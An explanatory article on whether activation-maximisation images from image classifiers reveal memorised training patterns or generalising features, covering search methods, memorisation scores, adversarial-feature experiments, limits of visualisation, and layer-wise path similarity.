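# Do strongly activating images show memorised training patterns or features that generalise?

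## How strongly activating images are made, and what memorisation means

Activation maximisation is a technique for studying a trained neural network, in which a researcher picks one part of the network and uses a computer to search for the input that makes it respond most strongly. For networks that classify photographs, the input is an image, and many papers call the result a feature visualisation. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues introduced the technique in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (2009), a technical report of the Université de Montréal. Researchers early on applied it to the hidden layers of deep belief networks, which learn from images without labels (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, 2013). *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019) compares the technique with 1950s neuroscience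 experiments in which Hubel and Wiesel showed images to a cat and found a cell in its visual cortex that fired for edges in a particular orientation.

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020) reports that synthetic images of this kind almost always produced activations about ten times as large as those of natural images. If a synthetic image raises a network's score for "bobsled" far above the score of any photograph of a bobsled, the network may have learned what bobsleds look like, or it may have stored its training photographs and the search has found a trace of them. To tell which, we need to know how the image was made and what it means for a network to store something.

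### Units, layers and logits

An image classifier takes in a photograph as an array of numbers, three for each pixel, and passes it through a sequence of layers. Each layer consists of units. A unit computes a single number from the outputs of the layer before it, usually a weighted sum followed by a simple non-linear step, and this number is the unit's activation for the image. Training consists of adjusting the weights. In a convolutional network many units share the same weights and apply them at different positions in the image; together they form a channel. The final layer has one unit for each class. Its activations are the logits, the raw scores for the classes, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities:

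p(i) = exp(z(i)) / [exp(z(1)) + … + exp(z(n))]

where z(i) is the logit of class i and n is the number of classes.

The target of a search can be a single neuron, a channel or a class output. For a class output, the researcher has to choose between maximising the logit and maximising the probability. A search can raise a class's probability by lowering the logits of other classes, without raising the class's own logit. For example, if three classes each have a logit of 5, each has a probability of one third. Lowering the second and third logits to 0 raises the first class's probability to 0.99, although its own logit is still 5. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, maximise the logit for this reason. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, in *Feature Visualization* (2017), got better-looking images from logits, but they leave open whether this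 is because searching through the softmax is harder.

Using logits also has a drawback. Nguyen and colleagues point out that maximising one logit can raise a different one even higher. For example, an image made for the hartebeest, an antelope, is likely to activate the unit for the similar-looking impala as well. It is therefore worth recording all the logits of a synthetic image, not only the target's.

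### The search, step by step

The search looks for the image

x* = argmax [f(x) − λR(x)]

Here f(x) is the activation of the target unit for image x. R(x) is a penalty that grows as the image becomes less like a photograph, and λ sets how much the penalty counts. The expression "argmax" stands for the x at which the bracket is largest. No formula delivers that x directly, so researchers approach it by gradient ascent:

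1. Start from an image of random noise. Starting from a photograph is possible too, but the search then easily ends in an adversarial example, an image that has changed only slightly and yet receives an entirely different label (a school bus that becomes an "ostrich", in a well-known case).
2. Run the image through the network and compute the gradient. For every number in the image, the gradient gives the rate at which f(x) − λR(x) would rise if that number increased slightly. Backpropagation, the procedure behind ordinary training, supplies it.
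3. Change the image by a small step in the direction of the gradient: new image = old image + η × gradient, where η is the step size. The weights of the network stay frozen throughout.
4. Repeat until the activation passes a chosen threshold or a fixed number of steps has run.

The procedure finds a local maximum at best, and often stops before reaching one. The searches in *Feature Visualization* ran for 2,560 steps and those of Zhu and Cangelosi for 1,000. Olah and his co-authors observed that results continue to improve as the number of steps grows exponentially, so the final activation depends partly on how many steps the researcher chose to run. Some methods instead stop when the activation matches that of natural images, which matters for layer-by-layer comparisons.

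### Why the bare search gives noise, and what regularisers change

When λ is zero, the search usually produces an image that looks like static. Nguyen and colleagues show one that a standard network classifies as "bell pepper" but no person would recognise as anything.

Part of the reason is that the search can change so many numbers. A colour image of 299 by 299 pixels contains 268,203 of them, each between 0 and 1. If the activation rises by only 0.001 per unit change in each number, shifting every number by 0.01 in the helpful direction adds about 2.7 to the activation, yet the change is barely visible. The objective does not favour a large, coherent shape over thousands of such small adjustments. The architecture also contributes. Many networks shrink the image as it passes through the layers, by skipping positions or pooling neighbouring ones. *Feature Visualization* traces checkerboard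 patterns in the gradient to these operations, but offers this as only a partial explanation.

Regularisers steer the search away from such noise. The simplest are penalties in R(x). An L2 penalty discourages extreme pixel values, and a total-variation penalty discourages differences between neighbouring pixels. Blurring the image slightly at every step has a similar effect. Smoothing of any kind also weakens real edges and fine textures.

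With random transformations, the program shifts, rotates or rescales the image slightly before computing the gradient at each step, so the search in effect maximises the average activation over many slightly altered copies. A noise pattern that depends on the exact alignment of pixels then loses its advantage. *Feature Visualization* used a shift of up to 16 pixels, a second shift of up to 8, rotation of up to 5 degrees either way, and scaling of up to 5%.

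Any image is a sum of waves of different frequencies, and the search can adjust the Fourier coefficients of these waves instead of the pixels, scaled so that coarse and fine waves carry equal energy. The possible images and their activations stay the same, but the direction of steepest ascent changes, and with it the local maximum that the search reaches. This was not enough for large modern networks. In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) found that synthetic images for a vision transformer, a network that treats an image as a sequence of patches, still had far more high-frequency energy than photographs. They therefore fix the strength of each wave at its average over natural images and let the search adjust only the phases, which determine where the waves rise and fall. They concede that a faithful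 picture of a spurious feature may need to depart from the natural spectrum, in which case the constraint would hide the feature.

Searching with an image generator produces pictures that look much more like photographs than those from the other methods. The generator is a second network that turns a short code, of 4,096 numbers in the version that Nguyen and colleagues describe, into a picture. The search runs over codes, so it can only return pictures that the generator can draw. But nobody can tell by looking which parts of a picture come from the classifier and which from the generator, whose own training photographs may have influenced the result.

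Current practice mostly combines the milder methods. *SALVE* (2025), for example, uses an L2 penalty, total variation and a series of random transformations. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) warns that hand-designed constraints like these may introduce outside biases into the image too.

### Choices to fix in advance

These settings affect the activation as well as the look of the image. On one vision transformer, Fel and colleagues' implementation of the Fourier method reached a logit of 3.22 with random transformations and 12.4 without them. With the natural-spectrum constraint, the logit was about 5 with random crops and added noise, and 11.7 with neither. Differences this large between two networks could therefore come from the settings alone. Researchers comparing networks should use the same objective, step size, number of steps, image size and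 transformations for all of them, and should choose these before seeing the results.

Experiments should use several regularisation strengths (λ), from almost none to strong, and report the image and activation for each. A pattern that appears at only one value of λ may come more from the penalty than from the network. Deeper networks also tend to need more and larger transformations, so a single setting can give a clear image for one network and static for another. Using the same range of strengths on every network reduces this problem.

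Several random starts are also necessary. Searches from different starts often converge to similar images, which rules out that the picture is an accident of the initial noise but does not mean that it is complete. One unit in *Feature Visualization* appeared to respond to the top of a dog's head, including the eyes. Adding a term that forced several images to differ from one another produced some without eyes, and fur texture turned out to be a better description of what the unit responded to. Another unit responded to two types of animal face and also to car bodies.

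### Memorisation of single examples

Whether a network has memorised or generalised depends on how it behaves on different kinds of data. Training images are the labelled images used to set the network's weights. Held-out images, normally the test set of a benchmark, come from the same source, but the network did not train on them. Shifted data come from a different source or different conditions, such as another camera or country. A network generalises to held-out images if it does about as well on them as on its training images. It may still do worse on shifted data, because held-out images share the quirks of the collection the training images came from.

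Vitaly Feldman, in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019), proposed a definition for single examples. A training procedure memorises the label of an example if the resulting network gives that label, whereas a network trained on the same data without the example probably would not. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, use it as a score:

mem(i) = P(correct on example i, trained with i) − P(correct on example i, trained without i)

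The probabilities are over repeated training runs, which differ in their random initial weights, among other things. In a made-up example, 96 of 100 networks trained with a photograph of an upside-down bobsled classify it correctly, compared with 12 of 100 trained without it. The photograph's score is 0.96 − 0.12 = 0.84, so the networks' success on it depends almost entirely on having trained on it. For an ordinary side view of a bobsled, the figures might be 99 and 97, giving a score of 0.02.

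Retraining without each example in turn would take millions of runs for a dataset of 50,000 images, so Feldman and Zhang used a method that needs far fewer. For ImageNet, a collection of about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, they trained 2,000 networks, each on a random 70% of the data. Any given photograph is then in the training set of roughly 1,400 networks and absent from that of the other 600, and the difference between the two groups' accuracy on that photograph estimates its memorisation score. About 32% of the training images scored 0.3 or more. Images with scores near 1 were atypical, highly ambiguous or mislabelled, while many of those near 0 were clearly typical of their class.

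If the training set contains the same photograph twice, leaving out one copy changes little, so the score stays near zero even if the network has stored the image exactly. The score is also defined only for labelled training examples, so a synthetic image doesn't have one. A high score for a photograph does not show which units are responsible. However, Feldman and Zhang retrained only the final layer, using features that a network had already learned from all of CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. Just 38 training images then scored above 0.25, compared with 18,099 when they retrained entire networks. Most of the memorisation therefore happens before the final layer, which is a reason to search on hidden units as well as on class logits.

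### Fitting random labels

In an earlier experiment on memorising a whole dataset, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016, *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*) replaced every training label with a random one and trained standard networks with their usual settings. The new labels had no connection with the images, so a network could fit them only by memorising. The table gives the results for networks trained without regularisation on ImageNet and on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes.

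| Network and dataset | Labels | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception, CIFAR-10 | True | 100% | 85.75% |
| Small Inception, CIFAR-10 | Random | 100% | 9.78% |
| Inception V3, ImageNet | True | 99.53% | 59.80% |
| Inception V3, ImageNet | Random | 95.20% | 0.11% |

Test accuracy with random labels is at chance level, 10% on CIFAR-10 and 0.1% on ImageNet. Training took only a little longer than with true labels. With both dropout and weight decay, two standard remedies against overfitting, the ImageNet network still fitted 91.18% of its random labels. On CIFAR-10, networks also fitted images of pure noise.

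The experiment showed that these networks can memorise their training sets, but not that they do so when the labels are true. Why they generalise when trained on true labels is still an open question, which *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) revisits. Random-label networks are useful for interpreting synthetic images because the experimenter knows that they could fit their labels only by memorising. Such a network can still learn ordinary features, however. In *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020), training on random labels first sometimes helped a network learn a later task on new images, because it had picked up properties of the images themselves. In other cases it hurt performance, because the later layers had specialised. An orderly texture in a synthetic image is therefore weak evidence that the network generalises.

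### Memorising some examples and still generalising

A network can memorise and generalise at the same time, and some memorisation seems to help it generalise. When Feldman and Zhang removed the 32% of ImageNet images with memorisation scores of 0.3 or more, test accuracy fell by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with about 2.6 points when they removed a random set of the same size. They attribute this to natural datasets containing many rare kinds of image with only one or two examples each, so a network that memorises the only upside-down bobsled in the training set will do better on other images of upside-down bobsleds.

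They tested this more directly on CIFAR-100 by identifying memorised training images that strongly influenced the classification of particular test images. Retraining without those images lowered accuracy on the affected test images from 72.14% to 45.38%. Some of this drop is an artefact of how people assembled the dataset, because the strongest influences almost always came from near-duplicates or from photographs taken in one session. More than 80% of the influences were weaker, though, and most of those pairs of training and test images looked very similar but did not come from the same set of photographs.

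In *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026) gave every ImageNet image an additional random label and trained a small extra output layer to predict it from the features of a normally trained vision transformer. The extra layer eventually got about 70% of these labels right, so the features carried enough detail to tell individual images apart. They then penalised features that allowed such predictions. Test accuracy rose by 1.5 points to 68.5% on ImageNet but fell on CIFAR-100. They suggest that memorisation is harmful when data are plentiful and helpful when they are scarce. Consistent with this, the penalty brought no benefit on reduced portions of ImageNet. The gain on the full dataset is hard to interpret, because the penalty was applied to the last layer and moved some of the memorisation into earlier ones.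 When they applied it to all layers, memorisation dropped throughout and test accuracy did not improve.

*Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) reports a small experiment on shifted data, using images of digits in which the 9 was rare. The authors trained 100 networks on random 80% subsets and measured how much including each rare example in training reduced the network's error on it. The effect was large, which they take as a sign that single rare examples matter a good deal for performance outside the training distribution.

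A network can therefore classify new images accurately and still have memorised training examples, and what it memorised, in Feldman's sense, may still be useful. The term "memorised pattern" is clearer if it is kept for a narrower case, where the network responds to something because of particular training examples and the response helps only on those examples.

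## What such an image could be showing

A strongly activating image could be showing one of five things: a memorised pattern in this narrow sense, a dataset-specific pattern, a predictive non-robust pattern, a robust feature or an off-distribution artefact. The images can look alike, but the network will behave differently on new photographs in each case.

### Five explanations

Suppose one training photograph shows a bobsled beside an advertising board that appears in no other bobsled photograph, and the network classifies the photograph correctly by responding to the board. A synthetic image for "bobsled" might then contain fragments of the board's lettering. These fragments would be a memorised pattern, because responding to them helps the network classify only that one photograph.

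A dataset-specific pattern predicts the label throughout one dataset, including its test images, but fails elsewhere. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, describe a network that associates green backgrounds with frogs. Its synthetic image for "frog" might be mostly green. The network would do well on the test images, where the frogs also sit among leaves, and badly on photographs of frogs crossing a road. Such a shortcut is not always visible in the synthetic image. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, describe a dataset in which all cows stand on grass. A unit could respond to the grass alone while its synthetic image showed a realistic cow on grass.

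A predictive non-robust pattern might be a faint texture, spread over the whole image, that is slightly more common in photographs of cats than of dogs. It helps the network classify new photographs, but pixel changes too small to see can reverse it. A synthetic image showing such a pattern is likely to look like static. A robust feature, such as the outline of a dog's head, also predicts the label on new photographs, but such small changes don't reverse it.

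An off-distribution artefact arises from inputs on which training did not constrain the network's behaviour. For example, a unit might multiply the contrast of a fine checkerboard pattern by 100 and add the result to its activation. If this contrast never exceeds 0.001 in photographs, the checkerboard adds at most 0.1 to activations of around 10 and has almost no effect on how the network classifies photographs. The search can raise the contrast to 1, which adds 100 and pushes the activation far above that of any photograph.

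| Explanation | Helps on its training examples | Helps on held-out images | Helps on data from other sources | Survives tiny changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised pattern | Yes | No | No | Sometimes |
| Dataset-specific pattern | Yes | Yes | No | Sometimes |
| Predictive non-robust pattern | Yes | Yes | Sometimes | No |
| Robust feature | Yes | Yes | Sometimes | Yes |
| Off-distribution artefact | No | No | No | Irrelevant |

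Some of these categories overlap. A green background predicts "frog" on held-out images and still does after tiny changes to the image, so it is both a robust feature and a dataset-specific pattern. A single synthetic image can also show several categories at once, for example a dog's head covered in a checkerboard.

### Why robustness is a separate question

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, give definitions that keep generalisation and robustness apart. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if

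average of y·f(x) ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

and robustly useful if

average of [the lowest value of y·f(x + δ) over all allowed changes δ] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0.

The averages are taken over the distribution that the data come from, not over the training set. A pattern that helps only on particular training examples therefore fails the condition for usefulness, whether or not it survives small changes. The advertising board is large enough that a tiny change to the pixels would not hide it, but it does not help to classify other bobsleds.

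The opposite case, a fragile pattern that generalises, is easy to construct. One example uses images of 32 by 32 pixels, which contain 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. In one class, each number is shifted up or down by 0.01 according to a fixed pattern of pluses and minuses, and in the other class the shifts are reversed. Independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 hides the shift in any single number. But a network can multiply each number's deviation from its average by the corresponding plus or minus one and add up the results. The shifts then total about 30.7, while the summed noise has a standard deviation of about 11.1, so the sign of the sum gives the right class for about 99.7% of new images. Changing each number by 0.02, about five of the 256 brightness levels on a screen, is enough to reverse the pattern. Real photographs are less tidy because neighbouring pixels do not vary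 independently.

### Classifiers trained only on non-robust patterns

Ilyas and colleagues tested whether networks learn such patterns from real photographs. Their experiment had four steps:

1. They trained a standard network on ordinary photographs.
2. For each training photograph they chose a target class and made a small adversarial change, so that the network assigned the photograph to that class.
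3. They relabelled the photograph with the target class. A picture that still looked like a dog might now have the label "cat".
4. They trained a new network on these photographs and labels, and tested it on ordinary test photographs with their true labels.

In one version they chose the target classes at random, and in the other they used a fixed rule, so that all dog images, for example, got the same wrong label. The table shows accuracy on the ordinary test images for CIFAR-10 and for Restricted ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet.

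| Training data | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs, true labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Changed photographs, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Changed photographs, targets by fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The results for the fixed rule are the most informative because every visible shape in that training set pointed to a wrong class. A network that relied on shapes would have failed on the test images, but the new network got 43.7% of the CIFAR-10 images right, compared with 10% by chance. It must have learned from the small changes, and what it learned generalised to photographs that neither network had trained on.

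In a second experiment, Ilyas and colleagues used a search close to activation maximisation. They started from an unrelated photograph and adjusted its pixels until the activations in the network's second-to-last layer matched those for a given training image. With a standard network, the results mostly still looked like the unrelated photograph. They then gave each adjusted image the label of the training image it had been matched to, and trained new networks on these images. The new networks classified ordinary test images well but had almost no resistance to adversarial changes. This also worked when the new network had a different architecture, so the images probably did not merely encode the original network's weights.

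A synthetic image that looks like noise may therefore show patterns that generalise to held-out images, so its appearance alone is not evidence of memorisation. The patterns could still be specific to these datasets, since the experiment did not include data from a different distribution.

### Replies and counterexamples

Goh (2019) argued in *Robust Feature Leakage* that some of the accuracy came from faint traces of robust features in the adversarial changes. He attributed at least 23.5 of the 88 percentage points in the random-target version to these traces. Engstrom and colleagues, the same team as Ilyas and colleagues, accept that this can happen and say it was a main reason they included the fixed rule. Under that rule the robust features belong to the wrong class, and small changes cannot reverse them.

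Wallace (2019) showed in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* that a network can also learn to classify test images from unaltered training images that are all mislabelled. He regards the original experiment as a special case of learning from another model's errors. Engstrom and colleagues reply that such errors carry information about useful patterns. For example, if a moderately accurate network labels green pictures "frog", including one of a horse on a meadow, a new network trained on those labels will learn to associate green with frogs, which helps it recognise real frogs.

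Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, gave the most important reply for interpreting synthetic images. He constructed adversarial changes that fooled one CIFAR-10 network while ten others, trained on the same data from different starting weights, still gave the right answer. These changes hardly ever fooled newly trained networks. He then repeated the relabelling experiment, shifting the labels by a fixed rule. A new network trained on images with ordinary adversarial changes got 23.7% of the test images right. When trained on images with his changes, it got only 2.5% right, and 75.9% of its answers matched the shifted labels for the visible shapes, so his changes contained almost nothing useful for classifying new images. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) likewise separates adversarial examples that use non-robust features from "adversarial bugs",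 which exploit blind spots in one particular set of weights.

Engstrom and colleagues agree that such bugs exist and say they never claimed otherwise. Activation maximisation could find either kind of pattern, because it follows the gradient of one network and includes no test of whether the direction means anything for other images.

Nakkiran also describes a case in which memorisation makes a network fragile. The task is to distinguish all-black from all-white images with a little pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. He trained a network on 10,000 such images until it fitted 99.9% of the labels. A change of 0.01 per pixel, on a scale from −1 to 1, then reversed its answer on almost every test image, whereas a simple linear classifier could withstand changes of up to 0.9. Stopping after one pass through the training data also gave a robust network. The fragility came from fitting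 the wrong labels, so a non-robust response can come from memorisation too.

Researchers also disagree about what non-robust patterns are. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many of them are small, highly predictive parts of features that people recognise, such as a cat's whiskers, rather than meaningless quirks of a dataset. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions how useful they are, arguing that if they were as useful as natural features, a network should learn good representations from them alone. Nakkiran objects to the definition, pointing out that for any robust feature there is a non-robust one that agrees with it on all the real data. The two differ only on inputs outside that data, so a synthetic image could reveal a difference that has no effect on photographs.

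### Recognisable images from adversarially trained networks

Adversarial training discourages a network from relying on non-robust patterns. At every step, the training program finds the small change to each image that most increases the network's error, then adjusts the weights so that the network gives the right answer despite that change.

*Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (2019) reports that direct activation maximisation often gives unsatisfying results on standard networks, but produces easily recognisable, high-level features on adversarially trained ones. *Fast Training of Deep Neural Networks Robust to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) found the same contrast on Restricted ImageNet. Images for the standard network looked like noise, while those for the adversarially trained networks showed distinct patterns that persisted across random starts, even when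 training used a fast one-step search for adversarial perturbations. Geirhos and colleagues also found that synthetic and natural images produced more similar activations in an adversarially trained network than in a standard one. For some units in the adversarially trained network, a photograph produced slightly higher activation than the synthetic image.

The noise in a standard network's synthetic images therefore comes partly from what the network has learned, and not only from a failure of the search. Ilyas and colleagues warn that regularising the noise away hides patterns that a standard network relies on. A clear picture from an adversarially trained network is better evidence of robust features, because the training discouraged reliance on non-robust ones. But it does not rule out a dataset-specific pattern, because adversarial training can leave the green background in place if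 it predicts "frog" throughout the training set.

### Why a maximum does not determine the rest of a function

Even a perfect search finds only the image that activates a unit most. Geirhos and colleagues examine what a researcher can predict from knowing a unit's extremes. They treat the unit as a function that assigns each image an activation between 0 and 1, and assume the researcher knows the most and least activating images and their activations. The researcher then uses some rule to predict the activation for other images.

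Guessing the midpoint between a unit's lowest and highest activation is never wrong by more than half the range. The main theorem is that no rule can guarantee a smaller error. For every unit and every rule, some unit has the same lowest- and highest-activating images, with the same activations on them, but the rule is wrong about it by at least half the range on some image. The theorem covers neural networks in general, networks trained to minimise their error, and functions that only rise or only fall.

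The proof uses pairs of functions like these, where a number x between 0 and 1 stands for the image. Function A stays at 0 until x = 0.5, then rises linearly to 1. Function B rises linearly to 1 by x = 0.5 and stays there. Both have a minimum of 0 at x = 0 and a maximum of 1 at x = 1. But at x = 0.5, A is 0 and B is 1, so any prediction based only on those extremes is wrong by at least 0.5 for one of them. Small neural networks can compute both functions exactly.

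Knowing that the function is convex, meaning that its graph never rises above the straight line between any two of its points, might help, but predictions from the minimum and maximum can still be far off. For example, f(x) = x is convex, and so is the function that stays at 0 until x = 0.5 and then equals 2x − 1. Both have the same minimum and maximum, but at x = 0.5 they differ by 0.5, so any prediction is off by at least 0.25 for one of them. At x = 0.6 their values are 0.6 and 0.2, so the researcher cannot tell whether the activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum. Exact prediction is guaranteed only for very simple functions, such as a straight line with one input. Knowing in advance that a function changes slowly can also help.

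The same reasoning applies to memorisation. Suppose that earlier layers reduce each image to two numbers between 0 and 1: s for how clearly it shows a bobsled, and b for how clearly it shows the advertising board from the single training photograph. Consider two units:

generalising unit: G = 0.9s + 0.1b

memorising unit: M = 0.1s + 0.9b

| Image | s | b | G | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training photograph with the board | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
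| New photograph of a bobsled | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| New photograph of a street with the same board | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Image with neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Activation maximisation produces the same image for both units, a bobsled beside the board, and each unit has an activation of 1 on it. Testing the units on a new photograph of a bobsled immediately distinguishes them, whereas a sharper image or a longer search would not.

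### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem rules out a guarantee, but it does not show that synthetic images usually mislead. It concerns the error at the single worst input, which may be one that no camera would ever produce, whereas a researcher may care more about the average error on photographs. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and that nobody knows how often ordinary training produces the troublesome functions. They add that their counterexamples are simple ones that a network could easily learn. Showing more images does not restore the guarantee, because two functions can share five or ten maxima and still differ close to them. The same holds for a unit's most activating photographs.

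Their experiments give further reason for caution. In a standard network, synthetic images had low path similarity to photographs of the same class through most of the layers. Someone with access to a network can also make its visualisations show almost anything while barely changing its accuracy.

### What people can predict from synthetic images

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* tested whether synthetic images are useful in two experiments on Inception V1, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. The synthetic images were made with the method from *Feature Visualization*. Participants saw reference images for a channel and chose which of two new photographs activated it strongly. In the main comparison, ten participants were right 82 ± 4% of the time with synthetic references and 92 ± 2% with natural ones. Without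 references, they scored close to the 50% expected from guessing. Their correct answers were also about 3.7 seconds faster with natural images. With only one reference image, accuracy fell to 65 ± 5% for synthetic and 73 ± 4% for natural images. A further experiment with 23 participants found no significant difference between experts and lay people.

Synthetic images thus contain information about how units respond to photographs, which the theorem allows. The task was easy, though, because the two photographs came from opposite extremes of the channel's activations. The comparison also favoured the natural references, since matching one photograph with another is easier than matching it with an artificial picture. The choice of photographs is more informative about memorisation, because they came from ImageNet's validation set, on which the network had not trained. People could recognise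 what a channel's strongest held-out images had in common, so many of these channels probably respond to patterns that recur in new photographs.

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) gave participants a harder task in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*. They made two copies of a strongly activating photograph and covered a square of 90 by 90 pixels in each, placed to keep the activation as high as possible in one copy and reduce it as much as possible in the other. Participants had to pick the copy with the higher activation. If a synthetic image isolates what drives a unit, people who have seen it should know which part of the photograph matters.

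| Reference images | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 60 ± 3% |
| Synthetic | 67 ± 4% |
| Natural, mixed or partly blurred | 66 ± 3% to 67 ± 5% |

Each condition had 50 participants, recruited online. Participants did slightly better with any type of reference image than with none, but the types did not differ significantly. Two of the researchers took the test and did only 1 to 6% better. Choosing the version in which the main object remained visible gave a score of 63 ± 1% without any reference images. The fixed size of the square limits how precisely the test can isolate a pattern, but the result does not support the idea that synthetic images are especially good at revealing causes.

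Geirhos and colleagues looked for signs that simpler units are easier to interpret, as their theory suggests. For 84 units of Inception V1, they measured how much the gradient changed direction at the start of the search and compared this with how well people had predicted the unit's activations. Units whose gradients changed direction less were somewhat easier to predict, with a rank correlation of −0.36. A second measure, how far the whole search path departed from a straight line, had no significant relationship with predictability. Geirhos and colleagues describe the evidence as preliminary.

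## Comparing synthetic and natural images layer by layer

If a synthetic image for "bobsled" shows something that the network uses to recognise bobsleds, it should activate roughly the same units in the layers before the output as photographs of bobsleds do. An off-distribution artefact, however, can produce a high logit through units that hardly matter for photographs. Geirhos and colleagues test for this difference by comparing the activations that two images produce in each layer. They call the degree of agreement path similarity.

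### Networks built to mislead

The idea came from networks that the researchers had altered on purpose. In Inception-V1, they attached a circuit of six units to a class output that responds to feathers. One unit is a small classifier that distinguishes photographs from synthetic images, with 99.49% accuracy on test inputs. The circuit passes on the activation of the original feather unit for photographs, but that of a doughnut unit for synthetic images, including the intermediate images generated during optimisation. Activation maximisation therefore produces an image of a doughnut, even though the circuit's output responds to feathers in photographs. With such a circuit on every class output, the network's ImageNet accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

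They also used a method that needs no classifier. In one layer of a ResNet-50, another common image classifier, they gave each unit an extra filter with a bias so negative that its output stays at zero for photographs. The filter switches on only at the much larger activations that a search can reach. All 512 units in the layer then produced almost the same synthetic image, and the network's accuracy did not change.

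Both networks are designed to produce off-distribution artefacts. A picture of a doughnut should activate the middle layers more like photographs of doughnuts than like photographs of feathers, so comparing activations in these layers should reveal the first manipulation. Geirhos and colleagues then looked for the same kind of mismatch in an unaltered network.

### How to compute path similarity

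The procedure has five steps:

1. Make several synthetic images for one class output. Class outputs are convenient targets because there is no doubt about which photographs they ought to respond to.
2. Collect natural images of that class and of other classes, and discard those that the network misclassifies.
3. Run every image through the network and record the activation of each unit in each layer.
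4. In each layer, compute the rank correlation between pairs of images. Average it separately over pairs of natural images from the same class (S_same), pairs of natural images from different classes (S_different), and pairs that consist of a synthetic and a natural image of the same class (S).
5. Normalise the result for each layer:

normalised similarity = (S − S_different) / (S_same − S_different)

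A value of 1 means that the synthetic image resembles photographs of its class as much as those photographs resemble one another. A value of 0 means that it resembles them no more than photographs of an unrelated class do. Values below 0 or above 1 are possible.

Rank correlation, also called Spearman correlation, compares the order of the units and ignores the size of their activations. For n units without ties it equals

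1 − 6 × (sum of squared rank differences) / [n(n² − 1)]

Here is a made-up layer with five units:

| Unit | Activation, photograph | Rank | Activation, synthetic image | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 5 | 90 | 5 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1.2 | 4 | 20 | 4 |

The squared rank differences add up to 2, so the correlation is 1 − 12/120 = 0.9, even though the synthetic image's activations are many times larger. Synthetic images often produce unusually large activations, and this alone does not lower a rank correlation. But the score also cannot reveal an artefact that consists only of excessively strong activations.

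In a convolutional layer, each position of each channel counts as a separate unit. The largest layer of Inception-V1 has 802,816 units (64 channels at 112 by 112 positions). Two photographs with a bobsled in different corners can therefore have a low correlation even if they activate the same channels, so the raw value of S means little without the two baselines.

The baselines can also be very close. If S_same is 0.42 and S_different is 0.40, a change of 0.02 in S moves the normalised value by a whole unit, such as from 0 to 1. Geirhos and colleagues left out the few layers in which the gap was smaller than 0.01. Anyone who repeats the test should report the raw similarities next to the normalised ones, because a striking normalised value may come from a tiny difference in raw similarity.

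### The result on Inception-V1

Geirhos and colleagues chose ten ImageNet classes at random and made ten synthetic images for each with the method from *Feature Visualization*. They took the natural images from the ImageNet validation set. Comparing all pairs of these images in all 138 layers and sub-layers would have taken about 1,800 years of computing, so they compared only every tenth pair from the same class, every hundredth pair from different classes, and every fifth pair of a synthetic and a natural image.

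In roughly the first two thirds of the layers, synthetic images were about as dissimilar to photographs of their own class as photographs of other classes were. The activations for a synthetic cat were as close to those for photographs of aeroplanes or pizzas as to those for photographs of cats. Similarity to photographs of the same class rose in the last third. Two other measures, cosine similarity and ordinary correlation, gave the same result.

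The rise towards the end is only weak evidence in favour of the synthetic images. The search maximises the class logit, so the layers just before the output must favour the class, however the earlier layers processed the image. Geirhos and colleagues also warn that a higher correlation in later layers does not show that the activations arose along the same path.

Low similarity in the earliest layers might also be harmless, since a drawing and a photograph of a cat may show the same animal despite their different edges and textures. Geirhos and colleagues accept this for low-level features, but they base their argument on the middle layers, which earlier work describes as responding to object parts and complex concepts. A picture that explains how the network recognises cats should produce activations in those layers similar to the ones natural images of cats produce.

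One of their reviewers suggested that synthetic images might fail simply because they come from a different distribution than ImageNet photographs. To test this, they computed new baselines from two other collections. ImageNet-V2 has the same classes as ImageNet, but standard networks are about 10 to 15% less accurate on it. NINCO contains only objects outside the ImageNet classes. In both collections, photographs of the same class still resembled one another far more than synthetic images resembled ImageNet photographs, except in the last few layers. They conclude that an ordinary distribution shift is not enough to explain the result, although synthetic images may lie much further from ImageNet than NINCO does.

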